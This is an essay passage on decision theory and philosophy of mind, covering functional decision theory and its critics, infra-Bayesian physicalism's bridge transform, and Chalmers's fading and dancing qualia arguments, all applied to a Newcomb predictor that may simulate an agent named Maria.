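Schwarz asks why Maria should suppose anything impossible, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem. That supposition isn't mathematically false, since such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor studied the function she actually has, so she would also have to imagine every predictor of that function behaving as if it were a different one. That objection seems weak against Schwarz's version. If Maria had already been a different kind of agent when the predictor studied her, it would have found a different function, without any change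 to arithmetic.

Schwarz's suggestion differs from FDT when the agent's character has no causal influence on the other system. Suppose an exact duplicate of Maria exists on a distant planet with no connection to Earth. On Schwarz's suggestion, Maria supposes that she had been a different kind of agent, and the duplicate would presumably still have been the same. Under FDT, she supposes that her function had a different output, in which case the duplicate would have chosen differently too. So someone who adopts Schwarz's supposition loses FDT's reason for cooperating with distant copies.

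She also avoids a strange result, which Schwarz illustrates with a man deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. But if he alone had been a different kind of agent, his father would still have had him.

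Schwarz offers the suggestion as a better way to state the theory, but he doesn't accept the theory himself. He thinks the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes. He also notes that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's earlier "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". Still, his version gives one-boxers the answer they want in Newcomb's problem, with much smaller drawbacks.

### Predictors from simulation to nationality

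How FDT applies to a predictor depends on how the forecast comes about:

| How the predictor forecasts | Does anything run Maria's procedure? | Advice under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| It simulates her in full | Yes | One box |
| It proves what her procedure will output | Not necessarily | One box |
| It uses a rough model of her reasoning | Something similar, at most | One box, if the model follows her procedure often enough |
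| It looks at her past behaviour | Maria herself did, if she reached those choices in the same way | One box if they came from the same procedure, otherwise two |
| It goes by her nationality | No | Two boxes |

The rough model doesn't have to be good. Let t be the probability that the forecast follows Maria's procedure, and suppose that otherwise the predictor fills the box with some probability g that has nothing to do with her. Then:

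- Taking one box is worth (t + (1 − t)g) × $1,000,000.
- Taking both is worth (1 − t)g × $1,000,000 + $1,000.
- The advantage of taking one box is t × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

With the usual sums of money, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever t is above 0.001, so it is enough if one forecast in 900 follows Maria's procedure. The same calculation applies if she doesn't know how the predictor works and t is her degree of belief that its forecast depends on her procedure.

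The row about past behaviour raises Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed. Suppose Maria took one box last month, when the clear box held $900. Strictly speaking, her decision function received a different input then than it does today. FDT doesn't yet settle whether her choice last month would have been different if her choice today were different.

### Predictors that run nothing of yours

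MacAskill objects that most possible predictors have nothing to do with your algorithm. A predictor might rely on your nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. It might know how you have behaved before, or have painted the transparent box your favourite shade of green, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. A predictor only needs to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem, so he thinks FDT would favour taking two boxes in the vast majority of such problems, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be the reason for adopting FDT.

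*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT favours taking both boxes against such predictors and argues that this is correct, whatever first motivated the theory. Demski grants that FDT seems to favour taking both boxes more often than one would like, but he doubts that anyone should take only one box against a predictor as weak as MacAskill's.

The case about nationality supports the defenders. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English person. Scots get $1,001,000 if they take both boxes and $1,000,000 if they take one. The English get $1,000 if they take both and nothing if they take one. People of either nationality therefore do $1,000 better by taking both. Someone who knows her nationality and the predictor's method learns nothing about the box from her own choice, so EDT also favours two boxes. Levinstein and Soares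 conclude that FDT does too for a blue-eyed agent who knows that the predictor goes only by eye colour.

FDT and EDT still differ when the predictor relies on a trait that Maria can't detect in herself, such as an unknown gene. Taking one box would then be good news about the gene, and anyone who thinks that is reason enough to take one box will think FDT is wrong about the case. But MacAskill overstates how often FDT implies taking both boxes. If Maria knows only that the predictor has an excellent record, then under FDT she should take both only if she is more than 99.9% sure that nothing in the predictor's method depends on her decision procedure.

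Even a prediction based on nationality might depend somewhat on the agent's choice. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it explains how they choose. If Maria is one of them and supposes that she chose differently, perhaps she should suppose that the other readers did too. That would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on, though Demski adds that it might not be enough to change the forecast.

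### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also imagines a physical process, such as the action of a gene, that inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT favours taking both boxes. If the money instead gets there because a person checks for the gene and puts it in, MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one box, since somebody is now making predictions. He sees no reason why that should matter. He then imagines the process gradually becoming more complicated until it amounts to a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's advice.

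*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that a person who only checks for a gene is no different from the gene, so the advice is still to take both boxes. The advice depends on whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, not on whether an agent makes the forecast. This answers the case of the person who checks for the gene, but it doesn't support the post's other claim that the gradual series has no sharp jump. The forecast must begin to depend on the procedure somewhere in the series.

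Demski replies more convincingly that any theory that compares expected values will reverse its advice after a tiny change if the options are close enough. An act worth 0.999 ranks below an act worth 1, and nobody thinks that this refutes expected value. CDT does the same when a coin decides which of two causal set-ups you face and someone slightly changes the coin's bias. In the calculation above, the advantage of taking one box rises smoothly from −$1,000 when t is 0 to $999,000 when t is 1. The advice changes at t = 0.001, and near that point the options have almost the same expected value.

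This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees or Maria is unsure about it. If dependence is all or nothing and she knows every physical detail, the advantage jumps by a million dollars at a single step, and MacAskill is right to find that implausible. Levinstein and Soares hold that even an imperfect approximation of you should vary with you, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees. They admit there is no full theory of how similar two algorithms have to be for dependence to hold.

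### Calculators with reversed signs

MacAskill's deepest objection to FDT is that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except for its minus signs. For 2 + 3, it shows –5. If people there use the sign as we do, the calculator works out the sum and then negates it, unlike ours. If they write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the two calculators do the same thing in different notations. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that what they compute depends on how we interpret them. Whether a predictor ran Maria's algorithm would then also depend on interpretation, and FDT would favour taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

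He adds a worry related to Putnam's rock. If a physical process runs many algorithms at once, some part of the US economy might match Maria's decision function. Then, when she supposes that she took two boxes, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that the calculators run different algorithms but share the part that does the adding, so both depend on the same function whatever the sign means. This seems right about calculators. Suppose the predictor writes "two" in its notes whenever it expects Maria to take one box, and fills the box whenever it has written "two". The odd notation makes no difference to her, because the box's contents still correlate with her choice. But the reply doesn't help with the economy, where there may be too many matches.

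Demski accepts that FDT needs facts about which computations are running, and says he needs them anyway. Whether an organism is suffering, for example, seems to him to depend on what its brain computes. Anyone who denies such facts can't be a computationalist about minds. However, he also mentions a way out for FDT alone, which is to treat dependence as subjective, as many people treat probability. Two reasonable people could then draw different diagrams and take different numbers of boxes. It would be much harder to accept that they could disagree about whether someone in the predictor was in pain without either being mistaken.

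### Matches that someone can build

Pragmatic FDT, a variant proposed in July 2026, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. It counts them as equivalent if someone can construct the equivalence. Two functions f and g match if there is a reversible way m of relabelling inputs and a reversible way n of relabelling outputs such that g(m(x)) = n(f(x)) for the inputs that matter. For MacAskill's calculators, m changes nothing and n reverses the sign, so they match and nobody has to ask what the sign means. The agent then decides in four steps:

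1. She works out what CDT would have her do and what it is worth.
2. She looks for likely matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each match, she finds the best way to choose if her choice also settled what the matching process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. She adopts the best of these if it beats CDT's option, and follows CDT if none does.

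The fourth step excludes the economy because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could use to her advantage. Under this method, the advice should also change more than once as predictors improve. Maria takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge of character, but she takes one box against a full simulator. If she could reliably tell whether she was inside the simulation, her best plan would be to take one box there and both in reality, which would get her $1,001,000.

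The relabelling matters less here than how the agent checks that a match is likely to be real, because Newcomb's problem has only one relevant input, and with one input you can match almost any process to any other. She can feed both processes many different inputs and try to make them diverge, or run randomised trials to find out whether the predictor tracks people's reasoning or merely something like a gene. For example, she could have a random half of the predictor's subjects study the case for taking both boxes before it examines them. The predictor should forecast more two-boxing in that half if it models their reasoning, but not if it reads their genes. The trial tests whether changing what kind of agent someone is changes the forecast, which is what Schwarz suggested Maria should suppose.

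A predictor could defeat pragmatic FDT by rewarding whatever the agent ranks second, and an agent who isn't clever enough to find a real match will fall back on CDT and lose the million. But as a way of choosing boxes, pragmatic FDT still answers MacAskill's objection about the calculators reasonably well, because Maria can test whether the forecast follows her choice without first deciding what an algorithm is.

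This standard is much less helpful for deciding whether Maria has a double. It treats two sorting programs as equivalent if they always return the same list, even if one swaps neighbouring items and the other repeatedly splits the list. A predictor can therefore match Maria on every choice of boxes without reproducing any of her reasoning. The standard also ignores any match that she can't exploit, but a simulated Maria would be equally real, or equally unreal, whether she ran in the predictor or in a machine that never affected anyone's winnings.

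## A formal test of which computations the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a mathematical test of which computations the universe runs, and the test doesn't depend on what Maria can exploit. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the result could not have been different without something physical being different too. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) repaired one part of the theory. On the view behind the theory, as Ogren describes it, a thing exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way.

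A rock in the sun would warm up at the same rate whether Maria's deliberation ended in her taking one box or two, so by this test the rock doesn't run her deliberation. This holds however someone labels the rock's temperatures, because the test doesn't require matching physical states to computational ones, the step Putnam exploited. The hard part is deciding what would have been physically different if a piece of mathematics had come out differently, which the theory leaves to the agent's beliefs.

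### Results, histories and beliefs

Kosoy and Appel begin with a set Γ (gamma) whose members each assign a result to every program under consideration. If there are two programs and each outputs 0 or 1, Γ has four members. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Each member also assigns results to programs that never stop, which is harmless because nothing physical could ever show those results to be wrong.

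Another set, Φ (phi), contains possible physical histories, each covering all of time. Different hypotheses can describe these histories in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields.

The agent's belief covers pairs of results and histories, such as "this program outputs 1, and the screen shows a 1". An ordinary Bayesian would give each pair a single probability, but Kosoy and Appel's agent has a set of probability distributions and treats all of them as possible. If it has no idea what a program outputs, the set includes distributions that put the probability of "1" anywhere from 0 to 1. This is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected outcome across the set. For technical reasons, the set must contain every mixture of its members, and the probabilities in a member may add up to less than 1.

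This way of reasoning is called "infra-Bayesianism". Kosoy developed it for agents that can't hold a complete model of their surroundings. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Filan's podcast, she gave Newcomb's problem as one example of why people should learn it. In that problem, the predictor simulates you, so you can't also simulate the predictor.

### Testing the opaque box

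The bridge transform takes a joint belief about results and histories and determines which programs are running. It adds a set α (alpha) to each pair of results γ and history φ. This set contains every member of Γ that the history does not rule out. A program is running if all members of α agree on its result.

Ogren illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α gives 63, the universe is running the multiplication. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the product, so nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out seven rows of nine objects.

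The definition has two conditions. A distribution ω over triples (γ, α, φ) belongs to the bridge transform of a belief if and only if:

1. ω gives weight only to triples in which γ is a member of α.
2. Suppose you take any rule that replaces members of Γ with members of Γ, apply it to the γ in every triple, discard the triples whose new γ is outside α, and then forget about α. The distribution you are left with must be one that the original belief allows.

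The second condition means that the belief still allows the same physical history after any change to the mathematical results within α.

Newcomb's problem is a small example. Let the only program be Maria's decision procedure, applied to the two boxes, so that Γ = {one box, two boxes}. Let Φ record only whether the opaque box is full. We have no idea what Maria's procedure outputs, but we are certain that the box is full if the output is "one box" and empty if it is "two boxes".

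If the box is full, α can't contain both outputs, because then we could change "one box" to "two boxes" and keep the full box, a combination our belief rules out. So α contains only "one box". By the same reasoning, if the box is empty, α contains only "two boxes". The history settles the output in both cases, so Maria's procedure is running.

Now suppose the predictor leaves the box empty whatever Maria's procedure outputs. Our belief allows an empty box with either output, so α can contain both, and we have no reason to think that anything about the box runs her procedure.

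Φ must describe only the box. If it also described Maria's hand, her procedure would count as running in both cases, because her own brain runs it. The test applies to whatever part of the world Φ covers, so we have to leave Maria out to learn anything about the predictor.

### Predictors that make mistakes

Real predictors are sometimes wrong, so the box's contents depend only partly on Maria's output. Kosoy told Filan that we should imagine the physical world with each output and see how much the two versions overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the program is certainly running, and if they are identical, we have no reason to think it is. In between, the amount of overlap determines the probability that it is running.

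Kosoy and Appel prove this for any program with two possible outputs, using the total variation distance between the two pictures. This is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that they give to each history. The highest probability that the program is not running is 1 minus this distance. The following application to Newcomb's problem isn't theirs, but it follows from their result. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time whichever way Maria chooses:

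1. If her output is "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99 and empty with probability 0.01.
2. If her output is "two boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01 and empty with probability 0.99.
3. The distance is ½ × (|0.99 − 0.01| + |0.01 − 0.99|) = 0.98.
4. The overlap is the remaining 0.02, so Maria's procedure is running to a degree of at least 0.98.

The box behaves just as it would if it followed Maria's output 98% of the time and a coin toss the other 2%, since 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. In general, a predictor with accuracy a runs her procedure to degree 2a − 1:

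| Predictor's accuracy | Overlap | Degree to which Maria's procedure is running |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50.05% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

On the original bridge transform these degrees are minimums. On Ogren's version they are exact.

The degree equals t, which in the earlier calculation of FDT's advice was the probability that the forecast follows Maria's procedure. That calculation favoured taking one box whenever t was above 0.001, which corresponds to a predictor accuracy above 50.05%. In this simple set-up, then, the bridge transform gives exactly the quantity that a follower of FDT needs to know.

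The score's connection to anyone's existence is less clear. Two predictors that are each right 75% of the time both score 0.5, even if only one of them ever simulates Maria in full. One might toss a coin to decide whether to simulate her in full or guess at random, so it runs a complete simulation half the time. The other might always apply the same crude rule and never run one.

The degree also depends on how much detail Φ records. Suppose the predictor simulates Maria perfectly and writes down its forecast, but an assistant misreads it 1% of the time. If Φ records only the box, the degree is 0.98. If Φ also records the predictor's notes, the degree is 1.

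### Why a single probability isn't enough

An ordinary Bayesian can't use this test, because almost every program would count as running. Suppose the box is always empty and we are 90% sure Maria's procedure outputs "one box". Her output makes no difference to the box. To classify her procedure as not running, we would have to be free to change "one box" to "two boxes" while the box stayed empty. But that change would raise the probability of "two boxes" above the 10% we assign it. The test therefore treats the output as settled and the procedure as running.

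Knightian uncertainty removes the problem, because our belief then allows "two boxes" to have any probability from 0 to 1. We can ask whether the world depends on a result only if we let the result vary freely.

The test gives an awkward result if we become certain that Maria will take one box, perhaps because we have read her published defence of doing so. "One box" is then the only output our belief allows, so her procedure counts as running even if Φ covers only a box that is always empty.

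Kosoy and Appel discuss the general problem under the heading "Are manifest facts objective?" If a hypothesis asserts a mathematical fact, the bridge transform always treats that fact as physically settled, so which computations are running might seem to depend only on what the agent knows. They tentatively answer that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, its own physical state depends on that fact, and a second agent who knows that the first is rational would have to agree. They add that it would be interesting to develop a formal theory of such agreement.

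This answer is reasonable for the universe as a whole, since if somebody knows that 7 × 9 is 63, somebody has presumably worked it out. But it doesn't help with the predictor, because our knowledge of Maria's choice is in our heads, not in the empty box. If the test can't distinguish the two when Φ describes only the box, we can't use it to find out what the box's owner computed.

### Programs that nobody can rule out

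The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls "liberal", can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. When the box is always empty, α can contain both outputs or only one. If it contains only one, every change of output takes γ outside α, so the second condition discards that change and nothing conflicts with the belief.

Kosoy and Appel allowed this because a closer look at the world might always uncover small-scale features that depend on further programs. A description in terms of quantum fields, for example, might leave out finer details, and we would not know about any programs running at that level.

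This approach severely restricts what an agent can want. Kosoy and Appel's agent prepares for the worst case. If it wanted some program not to run, the worst case would be that the program was running whatever the agent did, so the preference could never affect its choices. The agent's values therefore have to follow the monotonicity principle, which is that running more programs never makes things worse, so the agent can't prefer an empty universe to a miserable one.

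For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel suggest the following rule:

1. List the histories on which the universe runs the agent's program.
2. Give each of them the value of the worst possible life that begins that way.
3. The agent's result is the best value on the list.

If such an agent dies at forty after a happy life, it does as badly under the second step as if it had lived on in the worst way imaginable. If there are several copies, only the most fortunate one counts, so making another copy is never bad for the agent, even if the new copy is wretched.

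Most people can imagine a fate worse than death, and Kosoy and Appel admit that the principle is strange. They list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings are not perfect physicalists.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so what looks like a preference for death may be a belief about what comes after it.
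- We should accept the principle and its consequences.

The third response seems weak, because people who are sure that nothing follows death can still prefer it to torture.

Ogren takes the second route. The conservative bridge transform keeps only those members of the liberal transform in which as few programs as possible are running. It then adds the changes of result and mixtures needed to make a consistent belief. In effect, a program runs only if something in the belief requires it to. In the example of the box that is always empty, with no prior opinion about Maria's output, her procedure is definitely not running. With this transform, agents can value programs in any way, and a selfish agent can care about all of its copies, not only the luckiest.

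Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 but set it aside. They wanted the transform to respect refinement, meaning that a more informative belief should only narrow the possibilities for what is running. They expected an agent using a transform without this property to have trouble learning. Ogren acknowledges that the conservative transform lacks the property and gives a small counterexample that also applies to Maria's case. When we know nothing about her output, the conservative transform implies that the always-empty box doesn't run her procedure, but once we learn that her output is "one box", it implies that the box does. The extra information reverses the conclusion instead of narrowing the possibilities.

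Each transform has a serious drawback. The liberal one can never rule out that a rock or an empty box is running Maria. The conservative one can rule this out, but its answer can then change because of something we read. Ogren hopes that someone will list the properties a bridge transform should have and prove that only one transform has them all. At present the main support for the definition is what Kosoy and Appel, describing their own version, call its "pleasing mathematical properties". These are a good reason for mathematicians to study it, but not much reason to think that it identifies the computations that make up minds.

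The theory also lacks results about how well such an agent can learn, which Ogren thinks is the biggest remaining gap. Several of the later proofs use the monotonicity principle, according to Ogren, so someone still has to check which results hold without it. Kosoy believes that the theory can explain quantum mechanics. On her account, the universe measures every observable quantity at once, each with its usual probabilities, and we have complete Knightian uncertainty about how the measurements are correlated. When she spoke to Filan, she had sketched a proof that this yields the standard predictions. She has since renamed the whole theory "formal computational realism", partly because, on this view, a physical theory is meaningless unless it comes with beliefs about computations.

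### The predictor who goes by nationality

The bridge transform requires, as an input, a belief about how physics depends on mathematics. FDT requires one too, since its diagrams need an arrow from Maria's decision function to the forecast. The example of the predictor who goes by nationality shows how much the results depend on this belief.

As before, the box is full for every Scot and empty for every English person. Suppose that half the people the predictor meets are Scottish. Of the Scots, 80% take one box, and 80% of the English take two. Here are two ways to describe the case:

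| | Maria's nationality is known | Maria's nationality is unknown, and her output is treated as a guide to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full box if her output is "one box" | 1 if she is Scottish, 0 if English | 0.8 |
| Chance of a full box if her output is "two boxes" | 1 if she is Scottish, 0 if English | 0.2 |
| Degree to which her procedure is running, on the conservative transform | 0 | 0.6 |

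The first description gives a sensible answer, but the second implies that a predictor that glances at a passport runs 60% of Maria's deliberation, which is absurd. The second would also lead to bad advice, because with a degree of 0.6, taking one box would appear to be worth $599,000 more than taking both, although taking both is better whatever her nationality.

The second description mistakenly treats a statistical link as a dependence. If Maria's output is "one box", that is evidence that she is Scottish, but a different output would not have changed where she was born. The bridge transform can't detect this mistake because it only derives the consequences of the belief it is given, and that belief already contains an answer to the question on which EDT and FDT disagree.

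A physicalist agent could avoid the mistake by treating "Maria is Scottish" and "Maria is English" as separate hypotheses, each with its own histories, and remaining completely uncertain about her output under both. Kosoy and Appel show that the liberal transform can be applied to such hypotheses one at a time and the results then combined. Maria's output makes no difference under either hypothesis, so neither gives any reason to think that her procedure is running. A description based on physical laws would presumably look like this, because a person's birth is registered whether or not she later thinks about boxes. But then we already know from the physical description that her output makes no difference, and the transform only confirms this.

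Filan asked Kosoy how much effort it takes to specify these connections. She replied that the agent starts with a belief that favours simple hypotheses but allows any connection or none, then narrows it down with evidence. This works well for ordinary computers. Suppose you enter twenty programs whose outputs you don't know, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and later work out by hand that the screen was right every time. One hypothesis is that the screen shows whatever the program outputs, and another is that it shows a fixed series of twenty digits that happened to match. The second takes about 20 more bits to write down, so it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

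Evidence of this kind is less useful with predictors. A long record of correct forecasts is evidence against luck, but the predictor may be either simulating people or using good statistics. The randomised trial recommended in pragmatic FDT would help to tell these apart. But the trial changes which procedure people have, whereas the bridge transform concerns what would happen if the same procedure had a different output, which no experiment can bring about.

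### How much of Maria is running

If we grant the right belief, the theory offers something that earlier accounts of implementation lacked, which is a way to say that part of a deliberation is running. Suppose that Maria's procedure may or may not pass through a memory of her sister's advice on its way to a choice. Γ now has four members, one for each combination of memory and choice:

| What Φ records | What α contains if the forecast is "one box" | What is running |
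|---|---|---|
| Only the full box | "One box" with the memory, and "one box" without it | The choice |
| The full box and every step of a detailed simulation | Only the combination that occurs | The choice and the memory |

Kosoy and Appel call the first case "partial realization". A predictor that works out Maria's choice by a shortcut runs the choice but not the memory. Ogren makes a similar point with a man who dislikes getting wet and isn't attracted to men. He can conclude that he wouldn't enjoy a man's passionate kiss in a thunderstorm without his brain running the whole experience. His brain would need to run the full computation only to work out exactly how he wouldn't enjoy it.

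With this test, we can list as many aspects of Maria's deliberation as we like and check the predictor for each one. This is better than asking whether it runs "Maria's procedure" as a single item. We could include programs that compute the state of her brain at each moment, to compare the predictor with her in as much detail as Chalmers would.

However, the test depends only on results, not on the steps that lead to them. If we believe that two programs always give the same output, no history can settle one result and leave the other open, so either both are running or neither is. Like pragmatic FDT, the test can't distinguish two sorting programs that work in different ways. Someone who knows that 1,000 is even would be running the program that turns a coin over 1,000 times, at least with respect to its final output. The coin's intermediate positions would have to be tested separately.

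The test also fails to distinguish a process from its record. In the first example, Φ described only whether a box was full or empty, yet Maria's procedure counted as running, though nobody thinks a box of banknotes deliberates. The procedure would also count as running if Φ described only an entry in the predictor's notebook or a recording of her brain. Each of these objects depends on her output because something once produced that output, and the test detects the dependence without identifying what produced it.

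This matters less for the theory, because Kosoy and Appel ask what the universe as a whole runs. A full box is good evidence that something has worked out Maria's choice, but not that it went through her thoughts to do so.

### How an agent finds itself

Kosoy and Appel originally set out to solve a problem about learning. The usual mathematical models of an ideal agent treat the agent as separate from its environment, so all its hypotheses are predictions about its own observations. The laws of physics aren't stated in terms of anyone's observations, so to use them the agent needs bridge rules, which translate facts about particles into what its camera will show. These rules can be very complicated.

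This leads to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The agent takes seriously the hypothesis that a fundamental constant of nature changes whenever every pixel goes black, because that hypothesis is only slightly longer than the ordinary laws of physics plus bridge rules. A physicist would find this absurd, because there is nothing special about that camera.

Kosoy and Appel's agent needs no bridge rules. It knows its own program, which takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand, and then by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the program on the input "red room", and the agent should expect to see one. If the universe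 runs the program on no inputs, the agent doesn't exist there and can ignore the hypothesis.

The agent can also ignore the hypothesis that the universe runs every computation. In such a universe, every possible experience would occur whatever the agent did, so the hypothesis gives it no reason to choose one act over another. This is a practical answer to the views on which all computations exist, which may still be true.

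People don't know their own programs. Kosoy answers that the theory recommends a procedure, which can refer to its own program even if the person following it can't. This works as advice, but if Maria follows the procedure, she finds it in the universe rather than her whole self. The difference between the two was the original difficulty with the double.

The agent also needs to trust its memory, since it can't learn from observations that may never have happened. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold it responsible only for what it does after a real history. A history is real if the universe has run the agent's program on every earlier part of it, and if the actions in it are ones the program would have taken. This continuity is logical, not physical, so a night's sleep doesn't break it. A simulation started from a scan of Maria's brain would seem to qualify, because the real Maria has lived through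 everything the simulation remembers, but a simulation with an invented childhood would not.

The theory cannot count copies with the same history. Neal and Aaronson left open how many minds a computer runs if it does everything more than once. Kosoy told Filan that there is no such number, just as thicker wires wouldn't give a computer more copies of its program. On her view, the universe either runs your program on a given history or doesn't, perhaps with some probability in between.

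This answer is clear, but we can't use it to confirm that the predictor contains a second Maria. Suppose the predictor simulates Maria in front of the two boxes, and the real Maria later stands in front of two identical boxes. The universe runs her program on that history, and there is no further fact about whether it does so once or twice.

Copies with different histories remain distinct. If the predictor simulates Maria to fill in rows of a table that it never uses, her program runs on those histories too, and if she cares about her own experiences, she has to take them into account. Kosoy and Appel accept that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulations. They also accept that a selfish agent can suffer losses in situations that exist only in a simulation, but they call this an "artifact" and suggest two ways to avoid it.

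One option is to suppose that the predictor stops each simulation as soon as it has an answer. Under the rule that only the most fortunate copy counts, the interrupted copies would make no difference. But this depends on the monotonicity principle, which Ogren has given up. The other option is to give the agent values that count only copies in "baseline reality". That would require a way to distinguish baseline reality from a simulation of it, and Kosoy told Filan that, for a computationalist, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it.

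## Deciding whether a running computation is a subject

Suppose the predictor runs a complete simulation of Maria on hardware that meets every reasonable standard for carrying out a computation. The simulation goes through the steps of hesitating between taking one box and taking two. If computational sufficiency is true, someone is hesitating. Critics reply that a computer can simulate hesitation without anyone hesitating, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain.

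### Properties that survive a change of material

Chalmers bases his case for computational sufficiency on a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. You can move or stretch a system without changing this pattern, or replace a neuron with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. Most properties can be lost through such changes. An aeroplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even if its parts still interact as they did in the air, and a tube of toothpaste is no longer one if its contents are replaced with peanut butter. Chalmers calls properties that survive every such change organisational invariants. He argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants and that a combinatorial automaton can specify a brain's whole causal pattern. If so, anything that ran the automaton would have a mind like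 the one that goes with the brain.

This is easiest to accept for abilities such as learning and perceiving, which many philosophers define by what they do. Chalmers makes an exception for states that depend partly on the surroundings. A simulated Maria can't know that there are two boxes in front of her, because there aren't, although she would have everything that a brain contributes to such knowledge. Experiences are harder, because how a toothache feels seems to be a different matter from what it does. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, therefore argues separately that experiences are organisational invariants. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

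### Replacing a brain

Surgeons could turn Maria's brain into a silicon copy with exactly the same organisation by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. Her behaviour would not change, because the organisation would stay the same throughout. If the finished copy had no experiences, her experience must have either vanished when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron or faded gradually.

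Chalmers finds the first option hard to believe because no known fundamental law contains a jump like that. If Maria's experience fades instead, at some stage an apple looks faintly pink to her while she insists that it is bright red. She is sincere and attentive, and her reasoning is as good as ever. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. People with blindness denial believe they can see when they can't, but he points out that their reasoning is impaired.

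Searle imagines that a patient whose neurons are being replaced with chips would notice that she was going blind. She would want to cry out, but would hear her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could produce this horrified thought. Her remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips produce it.

That seems a good answer to Searle, but the premise about rational people is less secure. All our evidence that rational people judge their own experiences accurately comes from people whose brains are made of living cells. Anyone who thinks living cells matter to experience should expect this accuracy to fail as the cells disappear.

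The second thought experiment makes the failure harder to accept:

1. Suppose that Maria sees red where her silicon copy would see blue.
2. Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
3. Install the silicon version of that tenth of her brain next to the original, with a switch that connects one or the other.
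4. Flip the switch back and forth while she looks at an apple. Its colour changes each time, but the organisation of her brain doesn't, so she says nothing, and doesn't even pause.

Chalmers concludes that experience depends on organisation, not material. He switches only a tenth of Maria's brain because switching half might replace her with someone new, who would have no earlier colour to compare. He admits that the argument has gaps, since you can't swap parts between two brains that run at different speeds, or give Maria a different past by flipping a switch. Both gaps matter for a predictor's simulation, which might run much faster than a brain and might have started a minute ago from a scan. Such a simulation might see blue where Maria sees red, though Chalmers sees little reason to believe it.

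If both arguments are sound, they establish a law of nature. They don't show that experience is nothing more than organisation, and Chalmers says they are compatible with some forms of dualism. The law applies only to systems that share a brain's organisation in enough detail to fix everything the person would be disposed to do. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the law could hold even if nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. The law doesn't settle whether anything simpler than a brain has experiences, so it doesn't support the idea that a model of Maria's decision procedure alone contains a subject.

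A further step extends the argument from a brain made of chips to a program. The chips would be connected as neurons are, but an ordinary computer may work out each neuron's state in turn. To get from one to the other, Chalmers imagines tiny demons replacing the neurons. The demons then take over one another's tasks until a single demon does everything, recording each neuron's state on paper. If experience survives each small change, the whole system of demon and paper has Maria's experiences. The demon doesn't share them, just as it wouldn't share the experiences of an ant that crawled into its skull.

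Harnad (2012) rejects this step in *The causal topography of cognition*, holding that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. The disagreement is about whether two neurons still affect each other in the relevant way when every influence between them passes through one demon. Settling it would require knowing what counts as a separate part, which is the problem Sprevak raised against Chalmers's account of implementation.

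### Searle's room and the simulated storm

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions and he returns sensible answers, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and that people who expect a simulated mind to think confuse simulation with duplication.

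Searle did not restrict thinking to living things. *From Maps to Metabolism* quotes him as saying that only a machine could think, provided it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". On his view, a predictor could contain a subject, but not because of the program it was running.

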